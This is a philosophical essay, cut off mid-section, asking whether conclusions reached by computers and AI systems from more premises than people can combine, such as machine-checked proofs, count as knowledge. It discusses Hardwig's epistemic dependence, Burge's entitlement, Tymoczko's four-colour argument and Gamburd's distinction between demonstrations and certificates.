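# Machine Reasoning from More Premises than People Can Combine: Whether It Yields Knowledge, How to Check It, and Who Decides Whether It Is Wanted

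## What it means for a machine to combine more premises than people can

A group of people can collectively know every fact needed to reach a conclusion without any of them knowing the conclusion. Suppose a storekeeper knows that all the cough syrup in a village clinic comes from batch 40. A factory worker knows that all the syrup in batch 40 contains a certain solvent. A toxicologist in another country knows that any syrup containing that solvent damages the kidneys. It follows that all the cough syrup in the clinic damages the kidneys, but the three never meet, and none of them knows this. Someone could discover it by putting the three facts together, without running another experiment.

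A computer with access to the three records could do that, and anyone who then read the three sentences would see that the conclusion follows. That is harder to see when a conclusion depends on thousands of sentences, or takes hundreds of thousands of steps to reach. Computers have helped mathematicians reach such conclusions since the 1970s, and AI systems now write such proofs themselves. Mathematicians and philosophers disagree about what the results are worth.

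In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, the computer scientists Halpern and Moses (1990) call what the storekeeper, the worker and the toxicologist know between them *distributed knowledge*. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know that fact. Halpern and Moses use the term *fact discovery* for the change from distributed knowledge of a fact to some member actually knowing it. Their example is a network of processors in deadlock, each waiting for another. The fact that they are deadlocked follows from their combined information, but no processor knows it until a detection algorithm brings that information together.

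But the definition describes a person who has all the facts and also sees everything that follows from them. *Group knowledge and individual introspection* (2023) objects that the usual formal version gives unsatisfactory predictions when the members of a group differ in how well they reason. The difference hardly matters with three facts about cough syrup, but it matters a great deal with the axioms of geometry, because an ideal reasoner who knew the axioms would know every theorem that follows from them, and no geometer does. Gathering the premises and reasoning from them are therefore separate tasks, and a machine may outdo people at either.

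### Premises, proofs and proof checkers

A *premise* is a statement that an argument takes as given, such as an axiom, an earlier theorem or a published finding. A *deduction* leads from premises to a conclusion that cannot be false if all the premises are true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001), a program that makes deductions needs the premises, a conclusion to aim at and a set of rules for getting from one statement to the next. For example, one rule derives "p or r" from "p or q" and "not q, or r". The rules have to be *sound*, meaning that they never lead from truth to falsehood. A program with sound rules may still fail to find some proofs, but this is a much less serious fault than having unsound rules, which can turn true information into false conclusions.

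A *formal proof* is a proof in a logical language in which every step follows a stated rule. Most published mathematics is not formal in this sense, since authors leave out whatever a trained reader can supply. A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step obeys the rules. Its *kernel* is the small core that everyone has to trust. *Lean* is a programming language and proof checker, and most formal proofs written recently use it. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says that Lean was introduced in 2013 and that it appeals to mathematicians because they otherwise check and recheck their work by hand and keep finding small errors that invalidate a proof. In *The State of Lean*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), stresses that the kernel is small and that users can export a proof and have it checked independently. People need not write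 the proofs. Lean's official site describes a project in which people set the direction, AI systems write and review the code, and the kernel checks the result.

A proof checker tests whether each step in an argument follows, but not whether the premises are true. If the storekeeper had misread the label and the clinic's syrup came from batch 41, a formal version of the cough syrup argument would still pass.

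### Needing every premise, and adding premises up

The cough syrup argument is an example of *conjunctive* combination: it needs every one of its premises to be true. Take away the worker's premise and nothing is left of it. (The syrup might still damage the kidneys, for some other reason, but the argument would no longer give anyone grounds to think so.)

In *cumulative* combination, each premise adds some support and none is indispensable. Suppose that twenty small trials have tested a sleeping pill, none of them large enough to convince a doctor, and that seventeen found a modest benefit. Together they may make a good case, and removing any one trial would barely weaken it. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, lists the two kinds of combination separately among the forms that unnoticed knowledge can take in print, as "an undrawn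 conclusion from two or more premises" and "the cumulative evidence of weak, independent tests". Independence matters because if all twenty trials used the same faulty questionnaire, they would provide much less support than twenty independent trials.

Real arguments mix conjunctive and cumulative reasoning. The toxicologist's premise that syrup containing the solvent damages the kidneys presumably rests on many cases, none of them decisive, and this cumulative result then serves as one premise in a conjunctive argument. The distinction still matters because errors affect the two kinds differently as the number of premises grows. An error in any one of ten thousand premises can undermine a conjunctive argument, whereas a cumulative argument can survive many errors as long as they do not share a source.

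### How fast the combinations grow

A set of n findings contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so a million findings give about 5 × 10^11 pairs and 1.7 × 10^17 triples. A reader who judged one pair or triple every second without stopping would need nearly 16,000 years for the pairs and about 5.3 billion years for the triples. Most of the combinations would be worthless, such as a finding about cough syrup paired with one about the orbit of Neptune, but the reader would have to get past them to reach the few that matter.

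Hiring more readers does not help for long, because doubling the number of findings multiplies the number of pairs by about four and the number of triples by about eight. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996), which is about hypotheses that nobody has drawn from separate medical papers, makes the same point about science as a whole, which copes with its growth by splitting into specialties and so neglects the connections between them.

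A machine's advantage over people does not come from trying every combination of premises. At a billion combinations a second, it would need a little over five years to judge the triples and another 1.3 million years or so for the sets of four. The people who first tried to make computers prove theorems met this difficulty at once. *Early History of ATP*, a history of automated theorem proving, says that applying the rules to the axioms in every possible direction was sure to end in "a gigantic combinatorial explosion".

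The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a small example of how the explosion starts. The premises are that everything is P or Q, that every P is R, and that every Q is R. To prove that something is R, the program adds the denial of that conclusion and looks for a contradiction. A procedure that combines whatever it can takes twenty-one lines to find one and derives the same statement six times along the way, while a procedure that always works from its latest result takes eight lines. According to the same article, research problems require derivations of thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps, and a program without a good way of choosing what to combine makes no progress on them.

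So the advantage of machines has to lie in how they choose what to try and in how little they lose by choosing wrongly. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who surveyed what AI systems had achieved in mathematics by August 2026. He attributed their successes, mostly counterexamples, to wide knowledge and to exploring paths that people would have thought unlikely to lead anywhere. A mathematician can lose a month exploring one such path and finding nothing, but a machine can try a great many.

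### Four ways of exceeding people

People may be unable to reach a conclusion unaided because there are too many combinations to search, too many premises to hold in mind or too many steps to check, or because the reasoning is too unfamiliar to understand. "Unaided" here means that no machine does any of the reasoning, though people may use paper, libraries and colleagues.

A problem about Robbins algebras shows that people can fail at *search* even when they have very few premises to combine. A Robbins algebra is any system that obeys three short equations. The logicians Robbins, Huntington and Tarski, and many of Tarski's students, tried and failed to settle whether every such system is a Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". A program named EQP found a proof that it is, which William McCune published in 1997. Mathematicians already knew that it would be enough to show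 that every Robbins algebra contains an x and a y with x + y = x, and the program was given that hint. The Stanford Encyclopedia credits much of the success to techniques for handling equations in which order and grouping make no difference. Three equations are easy to remember, so people presumably failed because there were too many ways of applying them to one another.

The number of *premises to hold in mind* is a different matter. The conclusion that no extra train can run from Hamburg to Munich tomorrow morning may depend on thousands of entries, covering every other train along the way, the platforms and the drivers' rotas. If one entry is wrong, there could be room for the train after all. A clerk can look up any entry in a moment, but nobody can hold them all in mind at once. So nobody can see that together they leave no room in the way one sees that the cough syrup is dangerous.

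The trouble with *steps* is length. A proof is *surveyable* if a person can follow and check it from beginning to end. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ, but they needed a computer to check nearly two thousand configurations. In a 1978 lecture that Gamburd quotes, Haken said that the computer could print the whole proof on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?" Recent formal proofs can also be very long. Lean's news page for July 2026 lists a 1.2-million-line disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. People helped to steer that proof. Such line counts can exaggerate how hard an argument is to follow, because a formal proof spells out what a mathematician would skip. An argument that nobody could check by eye in Lean's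 notation may have an ordinary version that a specialist can get through.

Finally, a proof may be too *unfamiliar to understand*. Understanding here means grasping why a result is true, not just having good grounds to believe it. Clear examples are hard to find. Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, expects machines to produce proofs so strangely constructed and so tangled that no one could understand them in a lifetime, but the case that prompted this forecast does not go so far. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Gamburd reports that some ten thousand software agents produced it in eighty-eight hours, with 166 pages of text and 616,000 lines of Lean, and that when he wrote, soon afterwards, nobody had publicly claimed to have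 read all of it. But he grants that people can presumably read the 166 pages. An unread proof is not necessarily unreadable, and specialists may need only a month or a year of work to understand this one.

A result may exceed people in one of these ways and not in another. The Robbins problem exceeded them in search, though it had hardly any premises. The four-colour proof had too many steps for a reader, but the mathematicians who devised its strategy could explain it. Gamburd also describes work on the mathematics of fluids by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who used machine assistance and a collection of Lean proofs. Buckmaster conveyed the main ideas to the mathematician Terence Tao in half an hour by telephone, so the outcome was not beyond understanding, whatever the machine contributed to the search. Gamburd arranges proofs on a single staircase, according to how much of each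 a human mind has followed. This shows where a proof stands today, but not why people haven't followed the rest of it, and the remedy depends on the reason.

Adding more people overcomes some of the limits but not others. Henri Poincaré, the French mathematician, imagined someone rich and mad enough to pay assistants to verify a theorem case by case. Assistants can divide up a search or the pages of a long proof, but not the task of seeing how ten thousand premises bear on each other. Each would see only a part, and the group would be in the same position as the storekeeper, the worker and the toxicologist.

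### Steps that no longer have to fit a human mind

J. A. Robinson (1965), in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle*, observed that each step of a deduction had traditionally had to be simple enough for a person to grasp "in a single intellectual act". He thought the reasons were practical and psychological, since nobody should be able to doubt any step, however long the deduction. Logic itself requires only that a rule be sound and that there be a mechanical way to decide whether a step really applies it. Robinson concluded that when a computer applies the rule, the old limit on complexity is "no longer very appropriate".

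Robinson's own rule, resolution, is the general form of the "p or q" rule above. It combines two operations that earlier programs did separately: substituting terms for variables and working out what follows logically from the result. Robinson noted that a single application is often more than a person can take in at once, but that a person can still follow it "discursively", or piece by piece. His remark therefore does not by itself show that any conclusion is beyond human reach. He gave up the requirement that the steps of a proof be small enough to suit a reader. Gamburd finds the same indifference to readers in the training of AI systems in 2026, where the most important reward in mathematics is the proof checker's verdict, and a legible proof gets no more reward than an illegible one. Developers could reward legibility too if they found a way to measure it.

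### Three questions

Suppose a machine reports a conclusion from forty thousand premises, and a proof checker has accepted every step. If nobody has followed the argument, is the conclusion knowledge, and if so, who has it? The checker has tested only the steps, so how should people check the premises and the translation of the conclusion into ordinary words? And who decides whether the reasoning is wanted at all? The patients of the village clinic would want the three records combined, but the maker of the syrup might not.

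## The case that a checked machine conclusion is knowledge

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never examined the evidence, and many of them could not judge it if they did. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that they may still know it. If he is right, people can know a conclusion without following the argument for it themselves. That removes one obstacle to knowing a machine's conclusion, though a machine raises difficulties that a human expert does not.

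### Evidence that no single person has

Hardwig considers a layman, B, who has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe a proposition, p. B has not done the research himself, may lack the talent for it, and may not even understand A's reasons, but he has found out that A did the necessary work. Hardwig concedes that this is an odd kind of reason, because it is evidence about A and does not strengthen the case for p. Still, he thinks B's belief is rational, since otherwise individuals' beliefs would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

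Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a short 1983 physics article with 99 authors about particles with a property called charm. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 events and found 47 of the kind they wanted. Hardwig, who learned how the work was done from one of the authors, William Bugg, reports that many of the 99 would not know how the team had reached a given number in the article. The experimenters could not have revised the theory, most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment.

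Hardwig reduces such cases to a chain of five people. A knows that m is true, and B knows that n is true. C knows that A knows m, and that m implies o. D knows that B knows n and that C knows o, and that n and o together imply p. E knows only that D knows p. Hardwig thinks we must say either that D and E know p "vicariously", without having the evidence, or that the community of five knows p although no member does. Denying that p is knowledge at all would mean denying that most collaborative research produces knowledge.

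Now suppose D is a program that has combined forty thousand premises, and E reads the result. Hardwig says that a sound chain of appeals to authority "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". In his own chain, someone possesses each piece of evidence and someone has made each inference, even if nobody has done it all. When a program takes D's place, no person has made the last inference. So Hardwig's argument shows that E need not have followed the reasoning, but not that a program can replace the person who did.

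### Computers as instruments

The physicists in Hardwig's example already used computers to isolate the 47 events from their measurements. In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), the philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that computers extend people's mathematical abilities much as telescopes and microscopes extend their senses. Some instruments, such as telescopes, strengthen a sense that people have. Others convert something into a form that people can perceive, as sonar turns echoes into a picture, and still others detect properties that people have no sense for. A philosophy that counted only what unaided people can observe or calculate as knowledge would leave out a large part of science.

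Humphreys grants that people may be unable to follow what the computer does. He calls a computation *epistemically opaque* when people cannot directly inspect most of its steps. His 2009 article gives a more exact definition, on which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that bears on whether to trust the result. It is *essentially* opaque if a being of that person's kind could never know all of this.

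The definition covers two situations, and the difference between them matters here. Programmers may know every rule their program applies and still be unable to follow a run of a billion steps. But with a trained neural network, they may be unable to state the rules.

An instrument can give knowledge even if no one can explain how it works. Sailors relied on the compass for centuries before anyone could explain magnetism, and they had good reason to, because its readings agreed with the stars and with familiar coasts. People can test a program in the same way, on problems whose answers they already have. But then what they learn from the program seems to rest on experience, which is awkward when the conclusion is a theorem, because theorems are usually thought to be known by proof.

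### Tymoczko's challenge

Philosophers have traditionally held that mathematical knowledge is *a priori*, which means that its justification rests on reasoning and not on observation. Thomas Tymoczko, in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), argued that the proof by Appel and Haken no longer fits this picture. Appel and Haken themselves acknowledge that the computations make their proof longer than mathematicians had traditionally considered acceptable, but for Tymoczko the length was only the beginning of the trouble. His argument goes roughly as follows:

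1. Mathematicians accept the four-colour theorem, and they are right to.
2. A traditional proof is surveyable.
3. The four-colour proof depends on a lemma that a computer established by checking cases, and nobody can survey that part.
4. To accept the lemma, mathematicians therefore rely on a further claim, that a carefully written program on a working machine gives correct results. This is a claim about physical equipment, and the support for it comes from experience.
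5. So either mathematicians know the theorem partly by experiment, or they have changed what they mean by a proof.

Tymoczko described the proof of the four-color theorem as a traditional proof with a gap "filled by the results of a well-thought-out experiment". He did not conclude that the theorem was doubtful. He thought people can know what a machine has worked out, and he objected to the view that all mathematical knowledge is a priori.

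Tymoczko also imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. At first Simon gives proofs the others can follow. Later his proofs become too long for them, and eventually they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form. If it is more respectable, this is because people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

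One might resist the argument at its second step. According to Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein meant by surveyability that people should be able to recognise a proof and reproduce it as the same proof, even if it is long or difficult. Anyone can repeat a computer run, so perhaps the four-colour proof is reproducible enough. But it would take another program to establish that two runs had gone through the same million steps, so we would again be relying on a machine. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, points out that some formal proofs are surveyable, and that designers of proof languages have aimed at legibility. The argument therefore still applies only to proofs that are not surveyable.

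In his *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed making the proof of the four-colour theorem more convincing by using the computer more. He wanted mathematicians to prove that a certain program answers "yes" only if the theorem is true, check that proof with a proof checker, and then run the program once. A later version of the four-colour proof did something similar, using a general proof checker to verify both the mathematics and the computations. Other people were regularly using the same software for other work. This makes the experimental part of the proof much smaller and much better tested, though some of it remains because a physical machine still has to run.

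### Burge's reply

Tyler Burge denies the fourth step. In his view, people can rely on a computer without making its reliability one of their premises, just as they do with their own memories.

Suppose a mathematician on page 30 of a proof uses a lemma that she remembers proving on page 4. If her memory were bad, the proof might fail, but "my memory is reliable" is not one of the proof's premises. If it were, every proof too long to hold in mind at once would be partly empirical, including most proofs written before computers. Malmgren explains in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* that Burge regards memory in such cases as "purely preservative". Memory keeps the lemma available, along with whatever support it had, but adds no further support.

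Burge takes a similar view of relying on what other people say. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, gives the example of a stranger who mentions that she grew up in Spokane. Her listener has no evidence about whether she is trustworthy. Burge's Acceptance Principle permits the listener to believe her, because people may accept what someone presents to them as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason to reject it. The listener has to hear her words, but someone reading a geometry proof also has to see the ink on the page, and nobody thinks this makes the proof empirical. If the stranger had reported a theorem she had proved, then on Burge's view her listener could come to know it a priori too.

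Burge calls the listener's warrant for believing her an *entitlement*. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains that, unlike a *justification*, which requires being able to cite good reasons for a belief, an entitlement can be held by someone who can cite none and even lacks the concept of a reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement*, the idea appeals partly because it allows for knowledge in young children and animals, who do not reflect on their grounds for belief.

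In *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), Burge applies this to computers. His general principle is that "resources for rationality are, other things equal, to be believed". These resources include memory, other people, and computers that carry out mathematical reasoning. Appel and Haken knew what their program did with each configuration and why that mattered. On Burge's account, they could believe the theorem because of the mathematics the program had gone through, without having to infer it from the program's record. Someone can lose this entitlement if experience gives them a reason to doubt the machine. Appel, for example, once responded to an unexpected answer by saying that a wire must have fallen out again. But a belief need not be based on experience just because experience could overturn it.

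Burge's view finds support in a remark by the logician Saul Kripke, whom Sterpetti quotes in *Mathematical Proofs and Scientific Discovery* as calling a computation "just another mathematical deduction", one whose premises are the instructions. A deduction does not become an experiment because it is long. Tymoczko could answer that Kripke is speaking of the computation in the abstract, while Appel and Haken's only evidence that the computation had taken place was the output of a physical device. But a mathematician who relies on her memory of page 4 of a proof also depends on a physical system, her brain.

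The comparison with memory is persuasive up to a point. A person can rely on her memory without testing it first, but a mathematician who believed the output of an untested program would be careless. Burge's defenders can say that the tests only establish that the machine carries out the intended reasoning, just as a student must learn to read the symbols before following a proof. That reply seems too simple, because programmers keep finding errors in programs they thought they understood, and their confidence in a program depends on how well it has done in tests. Tymoczko may therefore be right that some of the warrant is empirical. On either account, though, people get knowledge from the computer, and the disagreement is about what kind of knowledge it is.

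### Whether a mind has to stand behind the machine

Burge does not extend the entitlement to every device that displays a truth. In *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory* (1997), he writes that people can learn the time from a clock but are not entitled to treat what it shows as an assertion or any other expression of reason. A person's assertion entitles others to believe it because asserting, reasoning and truth are connected. No such connection exists for a clock, which people trust because of their experience with clocks.

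A printout has to express reasoning if it is to be more than an instrument reading, like the time on a clock. Appel and Haken worked out the method for proving the four-colour theorem and left the machine to apply it, so the reasoning seems to be theirs. But Appel later said that the computer was "not thinking like a mathematician", and that it was more successful for that reason. If he was right, the printout did not just record what the two men would have written themselves, given enough time.

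This need not damage Burge's case. Appel and Haken could have said at any point in the run which configuration the program was examining and which rule it was applying, and they could see that the rule was sound. They did not need to be able to predict the program's steps. A chess player who understands the rules can tell that a move is legal even if she would never have thought of it, and someone who understands Robinson's resolution rule can judge a step taken by it in the same way. The entitlement therefore requires people to understand the rules, but not to have chosen the steps or to be able to review them all.

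### Systems whose makers cannot describe how they work

A language model that reports a theorem to be true does not meet this requirement. Its makers know how they trained it, but they cannot say what rules turned the question into the answer. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) suggests that such models may even use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, though it leaves open whether any model does. If one does, researchers might be able to find such a distinction inside the model, alter it and measure the effects without being able to say what it stood for.

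Accepting a model's output under the Acceptance Principle, as one would accept a stranger's word, requires that the output be an expression of reason, which is itself in dispute. Even if it is, reasons for doubt override the principle, and language models have given people many by producing false statements in the same assured prose as true ones. The remaining reason to believe a model is its record. Suppose a neural network classifies maps by whether four colours are enough to colour them, and has been right on every test. If it now classifies a new map as four-colourable, people have a strong inductive reason to believe the result, like their reason to trust a good compass, but they do not yet have a proof.

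The case for knowledge is stronger when the system produces something that people can check. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind used a language model to write and improve programs that searched for large "cap sets". A cap set is a set of points, chosen from a grid with three positions along each dimension, with no three on a line. The largest cap set known in eight dimensions had 496 points, and one of the programs produced a set of 512. Mathematicians verified that no three of the 512 points lie on a line. They did not need to know how the model came to write the program, because anyone could examine the points.

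A proof checker can verify an argument that nobody could examine. Suppose that an AI system produces a formal proof with ten million steps, and the checker accepts it. The people who wrote the checker understand its rules and could in principle say what it was doing at any point, such as confirming that step 15,435 follows from two earlier steps. Burge's entitlement, or Tymoczko's good experimental evidence, applies to the checker and need not extend to the AI system. The proof would still be a proof if it had come from a dream or a random-number generator. This is the best argument that people can know things that only an opaque machine could have discovered.

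A proof-checking kernel cannot check every kind of reasoning. An AI system may weigh twenty small trials of a sleeping pill and conclude that the pill works, but no kernel can confirm that it has weighed them properly. People then have to rely on the system's record and on whatever they can check for themselves.

Sterpetti raises a different objection, that machines cannot extend knowledge at all. He argues that mathematics and science grow by forming hypotheses and judging their plausibility, which is not deduction, and that no algorithm can choose which rule of inference to apply to which premise to reach a desired conclusion. A method that always chooses correctly may well be impossible, but a machine, like a mathematician, does not need one if it can make many attempts and a checker rejects the bad ones. EQP found its proof about Robbins algebras without such a method.

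Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, object that the checker is itself a program, and that it depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor that hardly anyone could audit in full. They conclude that people who trust the output have to trust an endless series of further systems. What checkers can miss is as much an engineering question as a philosophical one, but demanding a complete audit would also deny knowledge to Bugg and his 98 co-authors, who could not have completed one either. If knowledge requires only truth and good reasons, and not the exclusion of every possible error, people can have it without a complete audit.

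### Whose knowledge it is

Hardwig starts from the standard analysis, on which someone knows p if p is true and they believe it for good reasons. A proof checker presumably has no beliefs, so it doesn't know the theorem it checks. It is harder to say whether an AI system has beliefs. If it does, perhaps Hardwig's chain can end with the system that made the inference. Even then, it may be unclear which system that is. For example, each of the many software agents that worked on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof may have been in the same position as one of Bugg's physicists.

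The person who uses the result is the better candidate for knowing it. A mathematician may understand the statement of a theorem, make sure that the formal version expresses it, and see the checker accept the proof. She lacks evidence of the traditional kind, since she cannot go through the steps. But her belief is true and she has excellent reasons for it, and Hardwig would say that she knows it vicariously. Someone who reads in a newspaper that a computer has settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, without knowing what those are, has a weaker claim to knowledge. Hardwig describes a man who hears from an eminent physicist that a quark is a fundamental particle, but understands neither term. Hardwig leaves open whether the man knows this. One could say that the man knows only that the sentence is true.

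Hardwig suspects that people will find it easier to accept that the community knows, because this preserves the idea that a knower must understand the proposition and have the evidence for it. This works less well for machine conclusions. The members of Hardwig's community have the evidence between them, but in the machine case no member has made the inference. Some members understand the checker's rules, others have tested the software, and others can vouch for the premises. This may be enough for the community to know the conclusion vicariously, as the mathematician does, but vicarious knowledge does not preserve the older idea of a knower.

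The remaining answer is that nobody knows the theorem. Hardwig allows that a belief can be rational without being well enough founded to count as knowledge, so a sceptic could accept that people should believe the theorem and still deny that they know it. It is hard to see how the sceptic could base that denial on the quality of their reasons. Paulson observes that it is usually much harder to get a proof past a machine checker than to convince a knowledgeable mathematician, and a machine-checked proof leaves no room for handwaving. Mathematicians regularly claim to know theorems from published proofs that a few referees have read. If they know those theorems but do not know one whose proof a machine has checked at every step, then knowing a theorem must require more than its being true and having good reasons to believe it. The obvious candidate for the extra requirement is understanding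 why the theorem is true.

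## The case that a result nobody understands is not yet knowledge

A schoolchild may know that minus one times minus one is one because her teacher told her and her calculator gives the same answer. She does not understand why, but many people do, and she could ask one of them. Suppose instead that nobody could explain it and people had only their calculators to rely on. Several mathematicians think something essential would then be missing. It is harder to tell whether they think the missing thing is knowledge, because that claim is easily confused with the claim that mathematicians want more than knowledge.

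### What mathematicians want from a proof

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the geometer William Thurston measured the success of mathematics less by the number of theorems proved than by whether it helps people think more clearly about the subject. In a passage that Gamburd quotes, Thurston writes that mathematicians usually want understanding rather than "some collection of 'answers'". He thought the controversy over the four-colour proof showed that people wanted to understand the theorem "in addition to knowledge that the theorem is true". So he took it for granted that people knew the theorem was true, and his point was that this did not satisfy them.

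The philosopher Yehuda Rav made a similar point in 1999 with a thought experiment that Enayat retells. Rav imagines a machine called PYTHIAGORA that answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. (Logicians have proved that no such machine is possible.) If proofs served only to find out what is true, mathematicians could stop proving theorems and type in their conjectures. Rav thinks they would lose a great deal, because proofs contain methods, constructions and connections to other problems that the machine's answers would lack.

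What mathematicians do supports him. They look for new proofs of theorems they have already proved, and may value the second proof more because it introduces a useful technique or drops one of the assumptions. This shows that they want more than to know that a theorem is true. But somebody who looks for a new proof of Pythagoras's theorem thinks she already knows that it is true.

A formal proof contains much more than PYTHIAGORA's answer, because the methods may be somewhere in the file even if nobody has found them. The mathematician Andreas Thom, whom Gamburd also quotes, compares a formal proof certificate to the detection of a new star. Astronomers still have to work out what the star is and why it matters, but they know it is there.

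Other mathematicians emphasize what happens to the person doing the work. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems and proofs the "residue" of mathematical work, whose real product is human understanding. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, argues for total opposition to AI in mathematics, partly because he thinks people understand an argument best when they have written it up themselves. He compares mathematicians who pass on machine-written results to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice will either win one game and lose the other or draw both, and nobody would be impressed by the win. That seems right, but the novice may still know that her next move is good, since she has just seen a grandmaster play it. She can't find such moves herself or say what makes them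 good.

### Thirty lines that nobody can follow

It is tempting to think that people fail to understand machine proofs because the proofs are so long. The number theorist Akshay Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, gives an example of a short one. A group is a set with an operation that behaves roughly like addition, in which each element has an inverse that undoes it. Textbooks define groups by several simple rules. William McCune used a program called OTTER to prove that a single equation is enough:

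x · (y · (((z · z⁻¹) · (u · y)⁻¹) · x))⁻¹ = u

It is easy to see that every group obeys this equation, because almost everything on the left cancels out. The hard part is to show that anything obeying the equation is a group. OTTER's proof takes about thirty lines. Venkatesh prints the first three and challenges the reader to work out how to get from each line to the next. Breaking the steps into smaller ones would make each easier to follow, but it would make the proof unmanageably long.

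Suppose a student checks the thirty lines with a pencil, substituting one expression into another until she is satisfied that every step is correct. She may still have no idea why this strange equation can replace the usual rules. If knowing a theorem required understanding why it is true, she would not know this one, even though she had checked its entire proof. Many students are in this position with proofs written by people, and their teachers do not usually tell them that they don't know the theorem. Following a proof is therefore different from understanding why its conclusion is true, and an argument that knowledge requires one does not show that it requires the other.

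Venkatesh concludes from the example only that mechanical proof has not removed human psychology from mathematics, because a machine that gives people proofs they can understand or care about must somehow reflect what has meaning for them. Elsewhere, in words that Gamburd quotes, Venkatesh defines a proof as "an argument compelling consensus". A proof is supposed to convince everyone that it is valid without anyone having to replicate the work the way other scientists replicate experiments.

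Whether a machine-checked proof meets this definition depends on whether the argument itself must compel agreement. Mathematicians who trust the checker will agree that the theorem is proved, perhaps more readily than they would after reading a colleague's difficult proof. But Euclid's readers agree with him because his argument has convinced them. If nobody has followed the machine's argument, people agree because the checker accepted the proof. One could therefore accept Venkatesh's definition and say that such a theorem has no proof in his sense, but showing that nobody knows the theorem would take a further argument.

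### Demonstrations and certificates

Gamburd comes closest to giving that argument. He distinguishes a *demonstration*, which shows somebody why a statement is true, from a *certificate*, which makes the statement certain without showing anyone why it is true. He borrows a comparison from the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin, who says that being airdropped on the summit of Everest is rather different from climbing it.

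Gamburd calls a statement *revealed* if it is certifiably true, lies beyond the comprehension of the people who hold it, and is one they accept on the authority of whoever or whatever certified it. The word comes from theology. Thomas Aquinas separated the truths about God that human reason can reach from those that exceed it, which people must hold by faith. In Gamburd's view the Enlightenment set out to abolish the second class, and mathematics was the one subject in which it had completely succeeded. His argument goes roughly as follows:

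1. Until now, whenever mathematicians accepted a theorem, someone had understood a demonstration of it and could show it to others.
2. Machines will eventually produce certified proofs that no human being could follow in a lifetime.
3. Anyone who accepts the conclusion of such a proof will have only the certificate to go on, and so will hold the conclusion on authority.
4. Mathematics should not include statements that everybody holds only on authority.
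5. So mathematicians should not accept such a conclusion as mathematics until somebody understands it.

This argument does not show that the conclusion is not known. To show that, one would have to replace the fourth premise with the stronger claim that nobody knows a statement if everybody holds it only on authority.

Gamburd mostly defends the weaker premise. He says in a note that the certificate settles whether a statement is true, and that the community, by accepting it, decides "whether it is yet mathematics". His title refers to Homer's Sirens, and he stresses that they promise their listener more knowledge, not more understanding. Peter Sarnak, a number theorist quoted by Gamburd, describes a possible future in which mathematicians know that important statements are true but do not understand why. According to Gamburd, Terence Tao has proposed treating a proof as "incomplete" if no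 human can properly explain it, even after a machine has verified it. These views are all compatible with saying that people know the theorem.

In one passage Gamburd goes further and says that people now hold a revealed statement because of the verdict, and no longer because of its truth, which no one has seen. He compares the certifier to the sovereign in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who decides what his subjects must publicly accept as a miracle. If the comparison were right, it would count against knowledge, because someone who believes a thing on command does not know it, even if it happens to be true.

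But the comparison seems wrong. A sovereign can declare anything he likes a miracle, whereas a working checker's verdict depends on whether the conclusion follows, so people who rely on it are not just obeying. They can also test the verdict. Gamburd mentions a report of 17 September 2026 that someone had rebuilt and replayed the Navier–Stokes certificate, and Aquinas's believers had no comparable way to test an article of faith. Gamburd has other reasons to worry about companies that own the machines, but a checker's verdict is not a command just because a company owns the machine that found the proof.

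The stronger premise has distinguished supporters. John Locke held that demonstrative knowledge requires a person to see the connection at every step. The mathematician Hermann Weyl wrote in 1930 that formalisation changes mathematics from knowledge gained through insight into a game played with signs according to fixed rules. If Locke was right, nobody can know a theorem from a certificate. But then a mathematician who relies on a colleague's lemma would not know the theorem it helps prove, and the 99 physicists in Hardwig's example would not know their own result. Most people would rather give up Locke's requirement than accept these conclusions.

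### Proofs nobody has read and proofs nobody could read

Gamburd does not go as far as Locke. He considers the objection that mathematicians accept results every day without checking them, and answers that they treat an unchecked proof like a promissory note. The proof exists, and anyone in the community with the right training could ask to see it. If no human could follow the proof, nobody can redeem the note, and Gamburd says accepting the result becomes an article of faith.

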